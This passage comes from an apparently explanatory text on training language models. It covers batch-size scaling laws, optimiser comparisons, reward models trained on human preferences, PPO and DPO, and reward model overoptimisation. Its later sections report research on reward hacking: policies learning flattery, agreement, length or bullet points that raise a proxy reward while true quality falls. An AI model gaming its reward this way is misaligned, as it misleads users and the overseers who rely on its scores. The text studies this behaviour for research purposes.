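Fitting the new formula takes fewer experiments because the fit also uses runs with poor batch sizes. Schaipp obtained nearly the same result with only two batch sizes for each combination of model and data, or 28 per cent of the runs. A direct fit to the best batch size in each pair gave an exponent of 0.21 instead of about 0.57. Using a separate fit, Schaipp also estimated that a roughly fourfold range of batch sizes wastes at most 5 per cent of compute. For the running example, that range would be about 0.7 to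 2.9 million tokens if centred on the best value.

The three-term law is less reliable for other purposes. On StepFun's runs, its fitted E is about zero, which would mean that text is perfectly predictable. The split of compute it implies between model size and data also differs widely from that of a direct Chinchilla fit to the same runs. The law also assumes a well-chosen learning rate for every batch size, which still takes many runs to find. All of these batch sizes are for fresh text. With repeated text, Min found a best batch size about 3 to 5 times smaller than two single-pass formulas predicted.

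### Predicting loss from the full configuration

Formulas for one or two settings assume that all the others are already good. In February 2026, Zhang, Wen and Ma instead trained a language model to predict the final loss from a description of the whole run, including the network's size and shape, the amount of text, the optimiser, the schedule and settings such as weight decay and batch size (*Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*). They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 3,225 public training runs, all with models below 430 million parameters, to predict how far each run's loss would differ from a Chinchilla baseline.

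They then tested it on larger models, using up to ten times as much compute as any run it had learned from:

| Source of runs | Average error, Chinchilla formula | Average error, new predictor |
|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Marin, an open research project | 0.024 | 0.017 |

The Chinchilla formula is a weak baseline here, since it gives the same prediction for well-tuned and badly tuned runs. Choosing good settings is a harder test, and the predictor's choices of learning rate and batch size were about as good as Step Law's. It also learned that Lion, another optimiser, needs much stronger weight decay than AdamW. But its recommended learning rates tended to be too high for larger models, probably because its examples came from small ones. Its average error of 0.017 is also too large to identify the last few per cent of savings. The examples include no mixture-of-experts models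 and only two training datasets, so a laboratory would have to add its own runs before relying on the predictor.

### Fair comparisons of optimisers

Researchers have claimed that many new optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that much of this advantage came from poor settings for AdamW. Several studies had copied the peak learning rate of 0.0006 from GPT-3's recipe. For a model of 100 million parameters, retuning it made AdamW nearly twice as fast. In the team's own sweep for a model of 130 million parameters, the best rate was 0.008, about 13 times as high. A rate that is too high can also reverse the ranking of two optimisers. In one test with 520 million parameters, doubling the best learning rate for the optimiser Soap erased its lead over another, Mars.

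The team tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers separately, changing one setting at a time until the loss stopped improving. It compared only finished runs, because the ranking can change as the learning rate falls. The fastest optimisers were matrix-based ones such as Muon. AdamW scales each weight's step separately, while Muon adjusts the averaged gradient of a whole weight matrix together so that all its directions have about equal strength. The best matrix-based optimisers were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The team predicted from fitted curves that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

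That extrapolation now looks too pessimistic. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that the advantage shrinks with size mainly when teams don't scale the new optimiser's settings properly, and reports consistent gains with μP. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), ordinary Muon was still only about 10 per cent faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, but a version that holds the norm of each weight matrix constant was 20 to 30 per cent faster. At 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, this version's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's.

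A difference of 0.04 is equivalent to training on roughly 1.6 to 2.1 times as much text, according to the scaling constants used for the running example. That is far more than the gain of 20 to 30 per cent in the better-controlled test. The team chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so part of the difference may again come from poor tuning of AdamW.

Which optimizer is faster also depends on whether researchers measure data or training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon always did better with the same amount of data, but that AdamW reached good results sooner on small language models because Muon's calculations took over half of the training time. Wen and colleagues put the overhead below 10 per cent with a good implementation. Muon also lost more when the team picked settings at random. Large developers have still adopted it. *The Hitchhiker's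 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 among the models trained with Muon, and Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with no spikes in the loss.

### How much tuning matters

For a laboratory that runs careful small experiments, learning rate and batch size are probably a minor limit on capability. The loss is fairly flat near the best values, and predicting those values well takes a few per cent of the final run's compute. Finer tuning can still help. Mlodozeniec and colleagues gave 13 kinds of network component their own settings. At 50 million parameters, a model with shared settings had to train 2.3 times as long to reach the same loss. When they transferred the settings to a large model, the advantage was 1.32 times. That gain is worthwhile in an expensive run, but much smaller than the gain from ten times more compute.

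However, the public evidence covers only modest scales. The Apple team's largest test used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used roughly three million times as much. A small error in a scaling rule could become large over that range, so a leading laboratory has to check its predictions at several intermediate sizes.

Poor tuning is a bigger problem for research, because it can waste as much compute as the improvements researchers try to measure would save. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) showed that well-tuned Adam matched or beat LAMB, an optimiser designed for very large batches. Untuned settings, including a warmup too long for small models, also contributed to the 2020 advice to build very large models.

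Comparisons of network shape had the same flaw. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best width was about 100 times the number of layers, and many developers adopted that ratio. Dey and colleagues later showed that the standard settings had put deep networks at a disadvantage. With CompleteP, even a ratio of about 10 performed close to the best.

Comparisons of training text may be safer. Step Law's settings stayed within 0.25 per cent of the lowest loss when StepFun added Chinese text or made code more than half of the mixture, and within 0.5 per cent for mixture-of-experts models. But 0.5 per cent of a loss of 2.4 is 0.012, about as large as the gap in final loss between the mixture-of-experts model of Tian and colleagues and the dense model they compared it with. When two designs are that close, a study that uses one learning rate for both can't show whether the design with the lower loss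 is better or just better suited to that rate.

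## How a reward model is trained on human preferences

A base model continues text whether or not the continuation helps anyone. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, and it responded with three more story requests. When they asked it what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. Both responses are reasonable guesses about how such a page might continue. Training on human demonstrations of good answers and human choices between answers changes this behaviour.

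### From demonstrations to comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, called demonstrations, to prompts that came from customers or from the contractors themselves. For supervised fine-tuning, the team made 16 passes over these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. Next-token loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, a sign of overfitting. Raters still preferred the answers of models trained for longer, so this loss was no longer a good guide to quality.

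*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why imitation falls short. The loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. It also trains the model to imitate careless demonstrations as well as good ones. Finally, the model always continues text written by people in training but continues its own text in use, so an early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike what it was trained on.

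Demonstrations are also limited to what people can produce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach simulated robots movements that a person can recognise but can't perform. Choosing the better of two attempts requires only recognition, and in some tasks raters found choosing easier than giving a score.

### From a choice to a score

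To collect preferences, the developer has the fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt, and a rater ranks them. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. Each answer therefore appeared in several pairs, and when its developers shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

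The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The developer swaps its final layer for one that outputs a single number. In the running example, a model with 8 billion parameters, this replaces about 512 million weights with 4,096. The network reads a prompt and a complete answer, and the new layer turns the last token's list of numbers into a reward, r.

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

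P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Softmax converts the reward model's scores for two responses into the probability that a rater prefers each one. The loss is calculated as in pretraining, with the rater's actual choice in place of the next token.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model's predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and the update raises A's score and lowers B's with gradients of size 0.27. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The gradients then point the other way and are almost three times as large, at 0.73, because the model gave that choice a lower probability.

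The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same probability, so a reward of 1.5 can't be interpreted by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way. A difference of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

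The formula assumes that raters almost never choose an answer with a much lower score, but people sometimes click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of choices were random. In the example, this lowers the probability for A only from 0.73 to 0.71. The correction matters more when the scores are far apart. With a difference of 10, one mistaken choice gives a loss of 10 under the plain formula but no more than 3 with the correction.

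### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

In the 2017 study, raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of Atari games and simulated robots. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to describe in a handwritten reward formula.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language in 2020, using summaries of Reddit posts. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred a summary by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback over the poster's own 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43 per cent.

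In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method to almost any written request. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest version took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

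The small model's win shows how badly a base model follows instructions, but it is poor evidence about knowledge or reasoning. About 57 per cent of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and a model that answers a request with more requests will lose however much it knows. Preference training lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text into the updates reversed much of this decline, but not all of it. The 1.3-billion-parameter version was also slightly less truthful on one test than GPT-3 of the same size. Preference training made the model's abilities much easier to use, but it didn't have the same effect as making the model 100 times larger.

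### How well benchmarks predict results

The usual test of a reward model is how accurately it ranks answers whose order is already known. The first standard test, RewardBench, has become too easy, and some of its prompts leaked into training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of one popular preference set removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 brought no consistent gain on newer tests.

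*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts, mostly from unpublished real conversations. In most categories the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Researchers still use it in 2026, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). The table compares three kinds of judge from 2025. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, LMUnit is a 72-billion-parameter model that judges answers against written criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general chatbot.

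| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2 | LMUnit | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
| Several equally good answers | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

The category of questions with several equally good answers includes "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly favour red over green.

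These scores predict well how a reward model will perform in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose from 16 answers per question in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

The scores predict results much less well in reinforcement learning, where the language model being trained is called the policy. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against 17 reward models. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60, while some of the highest-scoring ones hardly raised it. The reward models that hardly helped had started from a different post-trained version of the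 policy's base model. A developer is therefore better off applying a top reward model's training recipe to its own model than downloading the finished reward model.

Other studies have found the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. One reason is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though ranking two answers in the wrong order should do little harm if the policy almost never writes them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes accuracy measures that weight each mistake by the harm it does in training. These measures usually predicted the quality of the policy better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

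### Larger and cleaner preference sets

Adding more pairs may not improve a reward model. Liu and colleagues, at the company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million pairs from public collections, where language models had supplied many of the labels. In an early experiment, adding 12 million extra pairs without checking them first produced a reward model no better than one trained on a small, carefully checked set.

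The team then cleaned the data. People checked a small part of it, and language models labelled similar pairs, with the human-checked pairs as examples in their prompts. The team used reward models trained on the results to choose which of the remaining pairs to keep and which to relabel. This left 26 million pairs. The 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a preliminary run, about 290,000 cleaned pairs were enough to beat that earlier model. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

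The quality of the human checking mattered a great deal. In a smaller experiment, the starting reward model averaged 71.0:

| What the raters had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what makes a good answer | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, chatbots and other tools | 3.2 |

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one. On tests with planted errors or evasive answers, the loss fell as a power law as the number of training pairs grew. On questions with a checkable answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones. On tests of taste, more data brought no clear improvement at any model size.

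The forum votes came from people, which may explain why they were more useful than Skywork's uncleaned pairs. The flat results on taste are harder to interpret. The WorldPM team suspects that its models learned to give less weight to style, while the tests favoured long and elaborate answers. But a model trained on Skywork's cleaned data predicted chatbot users' choices with 77 per cent accuracy, compared with 64 per cent for the best earlier open model. Reward models therefore seem able to learn taste from suitable data, and people voting on StackExchange may want different things from people chatting with an assistant.

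### Faults in the human signal

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, which limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. If every pair of responses either got a unanimous choice or split raters evenly, a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match a single rater 73 per cent of the time. If every pair divided raters to the same degree, it would match 84 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72 per cent of the choices made by raters whose data they were trained on and 70 per cent of those made by other raters, so they had little room to improve on that kind of data.

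Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that much of this disagreement is information that training discards. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer answers with caveats. The Bradley-Terry loss fits this with a difference of 0.41 in reward, and a policy that maximises reward will then give everyone direct answers. The difference would be the same if every rater mildly preferred directness, so it doesn't show whether raters are split into two groups. Gârbacea proposes adapting models to individual users within shared safety limits, and acknowledges that this could create filter bubbles and make manipulation easier. Success is also difficult to measure. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduces a test of how well reward models capture individual preferences, but its ranking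 of reward models has a correlation of only 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning.

The signal also depends on who the raters are and what the developer tells them. InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and OpenAI instructed them to reward humility. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that rewarding humility taught the model to hedge. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

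Length is another distortion. Stiennon and colleagues' models learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the advantage that feedback gave their 6.7-billion-parameter model over one trained on demonstrations. The benchmark RM-Bench measures such biases by restyling the weaker answer to look more polished, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter reward model trained on a widely used public preference set chose correctly 87.6 per cent of the time when style favoured the better answer, 70.6 per cent when style was equal and 42.4 per cent, which is below chance, when style favoured the worse one. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.0, 95.0 and 86.5 per cent, so this bias depends heavily on the training data.

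Flattery works in a similar way. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that agreement, politeness and an authoritative tone often accompany answers that raters like. These traits are also easier to produce than better content, so training amplifies them. Pushing the policy too far in this direction is a form of overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

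Finally, raters can't always tell which answer is right, and if a false answer looks more convincing than a true one, they will train the reward model to prefer it. OpenAI generally told its raters to skip questions outside their expertise, and it had only one rater judge most pairs. In Skywork's experiment, access to notes and tools raised the benefit of raters' work from 0.4 points to 3.2, which suggests that unaided raters miss a lot.

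### AI feedback and written criteria

For answers that a program can't check, the main alternative to human raters is AI feedback, in which a language model chooses between answers. It is cheap and fast, but the reward model learns the judge's errors, and the policy can learn to produce whatever that judge prefers. In Skywork's experiments, filtering pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had labelled added 0.9 points. Liu and colleagues note that weak judges may explain part of the poor result, so newer models might do better.

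Developers can give the judge written principles to follow. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as constitutional AI, in which a model compares two answers according to a principle such as choosing the less harmful one. Developers can read and edit the principles, whereas the standards behind a set of human choices are only implicit. The judge still has to interpret the principles, so vague ones leave room for its own biases.

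A rubric lists criteria for a type of answer, or even for a single prompt. For a request to summarise a contract, it might require the end date, the penalties and a length below 200 words. Scoring each criterion separately makes a missing fact harder to overlook in a well-written answer. In the RewardBench 2 results, LMUnit, which scores answers against written criteria, beat Skywork's reward model on factual accuracy and on questions with several good answers. It did worse on precise instructions, where explicit criteria might seem most useful, and it had a slightly lower average despite being nine times larger. These results suggest that written criteria are a good alternative to a large, clean preference set, but not clearly better.

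### Judges that reason before they score

Generative reward models write out an analysis before giving a verdict. This helps when the model can work out the right answer. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 74.8 at low effort and 86.2 at high effort, compared with 80.0 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. The higher setting added 20 points on reasoning problems and 17 on code, but less than 5 on knowledge questions, where Skywork's model remained ahead.

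A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone whose presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a cold, clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained with this judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

Lai and colleagues compared two judges with nearly the same accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy:

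| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 20.1% | Kept improving |
| RRM-32B | 88.5% | 36.7% | Got worse |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, so the developer would have seen no warning in the training scores. Comparing two judges can't prove that unsound reasons caused the collapse, because the judges also differ in size and training. The measure of soundness is also uncertain, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, which favours judges that reason like Gemini.

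The team then trained judges with reinforcement learning. When it rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts, the share with unsound reasons rose from 20 to 29 per cent. When it gave a reward only if the verdict was correct and the reasons matched Gemini's, the share fell to 15 per cent and accuracy rose to 92 per cent. Policies trained with such judges also improved in science, coding and instruction following. The method needs a reliable verdict and a sound explanation for every training pair, so it can't correct errors that the human raters and Gemini share.

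## Training the model against the reward model

A reward model can score millions of answers without a person judging each one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train the policy. But the reward model is reliable only for answers like those the raters compared, so the developer has to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point.

### The objective

Training looks for the policy π that maximises

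average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and r is the reward model's score. The reference model π_ref is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, which is also where the policy starts. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference model rarely writes. The hyperparameter β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

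Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β = 1, a policy that always answered C would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. Its total of 0.39 is lower than the 0.70 that the reference model gets with no penalty. The best policy gets a total of 1.03.

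*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

### One update

A prompt has too many possible answers to list, so training uses samples. Backpropagation can't pass through the random draw of a token, so the program can't compute the gradient of the reward directly. Instead, it samples an answer, scores it, and subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt, to get the advantage. It then computes the gradient that would make the sampled answer more probable, as in pretraining, and multiplies it by the advantage. A positive advantage raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it.

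In the example, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the penalty is zero and the average reward is 0.7. If the program samples C, the advantage is 1.3. With a learning rate of 0.5 applied to the three answers' scores, C's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.36. If it samples A instead, the advantage is −0.7 and A's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.43. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the program subtracts the penalty, β × (ln π − ln π_ref), from each reward.

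This method is wasteful because each batch of answers is slow to generate but supports only one update. A single reward also covers hundreds of tokens, so the weak sentences in a good answer become more probable too. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which addresses both problems.

PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict the final reward from the text so far. If the prediction improves after a particular sentence, the tokens in that sentence get a larger advantage. PPO also makes several passes over each batch, which would normally push the policy too far. To prevent this, it computes the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the program sampled it, and maximises

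min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 when sampled. If its advantage is positive, the incentive to raise it further disappears at 0.36. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower it disappears at 0.24. When an update has moved the probability the wrong way, the minimum leaves the full gradient in place to correct it.

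Clipping limits the change from a recent version of the policy, while the KL penalty limits the total change from the reference model. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation, one that takes little compute, to a strict limit on each policy change. On seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, Schulman and colleagues' method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The networks in those tests had two hidden layers of 64 units, so the size of the effect may be different for language models.

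PPO usually needs four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. If all four were the size of the running example, they would total 32 billion parameters. GRPO does without the value function by sampling several answers to each prompt and using their average reward as the baseline. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found little difference in quality between the two methods. With 16 answers per prompt and a 9-billion-parameter reward model, PPO averaged 53.0 on five benchmarks and GRPO averaged 53.1.

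### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the best possible policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is best because the objective can be rewritten as β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, which maximizes the objective. In the three-answer example with β = 1, Z is 2.79, which gives the probabilities in the table.

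Nobody can compute Z for real text, but it turns out not to matter. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. Putting the policy being trained in place of π* gives a loss for each pair, where y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected:

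loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start all the ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers it only to 0.63. Predicting the rater's choice with 73 per cent confidence takes a relative change of e^10, or about 22,000. That is less drastic than it sounds. If the change came entirely from a chosen answer of 200 tokens, each token would need to become about 5 per cent more probable.

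In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue, and it is much simpler to run. But it learns from a fixed set of answers, often generated by an earlier or different model, and gets no feedback on the answers the policy generates during training. Without a reward model, the developer also can't score answers to new, unlabeled prompts. And because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, it can fall while both answers become less probable.

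Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to avoid the first problem in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* by collecting new choices throughout training while still updating the policy directly. Their best version without a reward model did somewhat better than ordinary offline RLHF but clearly worse than their online method with a reward model.

### Overoptimisation

Researchers had often seen policies get worse as their reward rose, but measuring this with human raters was expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model's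 score as the measure of true quality.

In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, it scored "A sponge" highest, which had a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it scored a sentence about tornadoes and sharp debris highest. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include an answer that the proxy badly overrates.

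Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − γd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − γ ln d)

The constants α and γ (β in the original paper) come from separate fits for each method. Roughly, α measures how quickly true quality improves at first, and γ how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2γ) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/γ − 1) for reinforcement learning. With illustrative constants of α = 1 and γ = 0.4, reinforcement learning gives:

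| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

Larger proxies had a smaller γ, while α for reinforcement learning stayed about the same. In the example, lowering γ from 0.4 to 0.35 would raise the peak by 25 per cent and double the KL divergence at which it occurs. A modestly more robust reward model can therefore allow much more training.

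Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be correct near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning change the policy in different ways, so a KL divergence that is safe for one isn't necessarily safe for the other.

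The KL penalty was a weaker safeguard than its place in the objective suggests. In these experiments it worked like early stopping, because at any given KL divergence the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters. Still, a penalty can only keep the policy away from answers that the reward model scores wrongly; it can't correct the scores.

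### Which remedies worked

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that drop the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Research cited by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers cautiously, can reduce the damage.

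A more direct remedy is to collect new judgements of the policy's current answers and update the reward model. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add γ × d × ln k to the final gold score. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that distances, as measured by d, add up across rounds.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested repeated updates on two tasks that no program can check. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model played the human expert, writing a detailed critique and a score for each answer. The policy's own base version served as the cheap proxy judge. The table shows how much of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores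 each method recovered, and how many fewer expert judgements it used:

| Proxy judge | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated by rewriting its prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Retrained on the critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Retrained on more critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | |

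Fresh judgements alone didn't prevent overoptimisation. When the team trained a proxy on the same number of story judgements but kept only the scores, the policy overoptimised within 200 steps of every update. The critiques apparently taught the proxy something about why a story was good, which made it harder to exploit. The timing of updates also matters, because Ye and Benton found overoptimisation difficult to undo. They ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods mean little.

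Repeated updates are also risky. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots. New human judgements help only if the raters can see the faults.

### What more labels buy

Aouad and colleagues give a theoretical reason why each extra label should be worth less than the last. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers and gives no information about any others. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The best of n random answers then beats the average by roughly s × √(2 ln n). Even if every labelled answer were a possible response to the user's prompt, the gain could not exceed

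s × √(2 ln(1 + 2M))

This ceiling is 4.5 standard deviations for 10,000 labels and 4.9 for 100,000. A separate argument shows that the gain is at most s × √(2K) for a KL divergence of K, which explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality rise roughly in proportion to d at first. The two limits imply that K should grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many labels would justify raising K by only about 2.3.

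To test the theory, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality, one in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, and a straight line in M explained only 57 per cent. The results therefore strongly support slow growth but barely distinguish between the two curves. The study used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy or use human labels.

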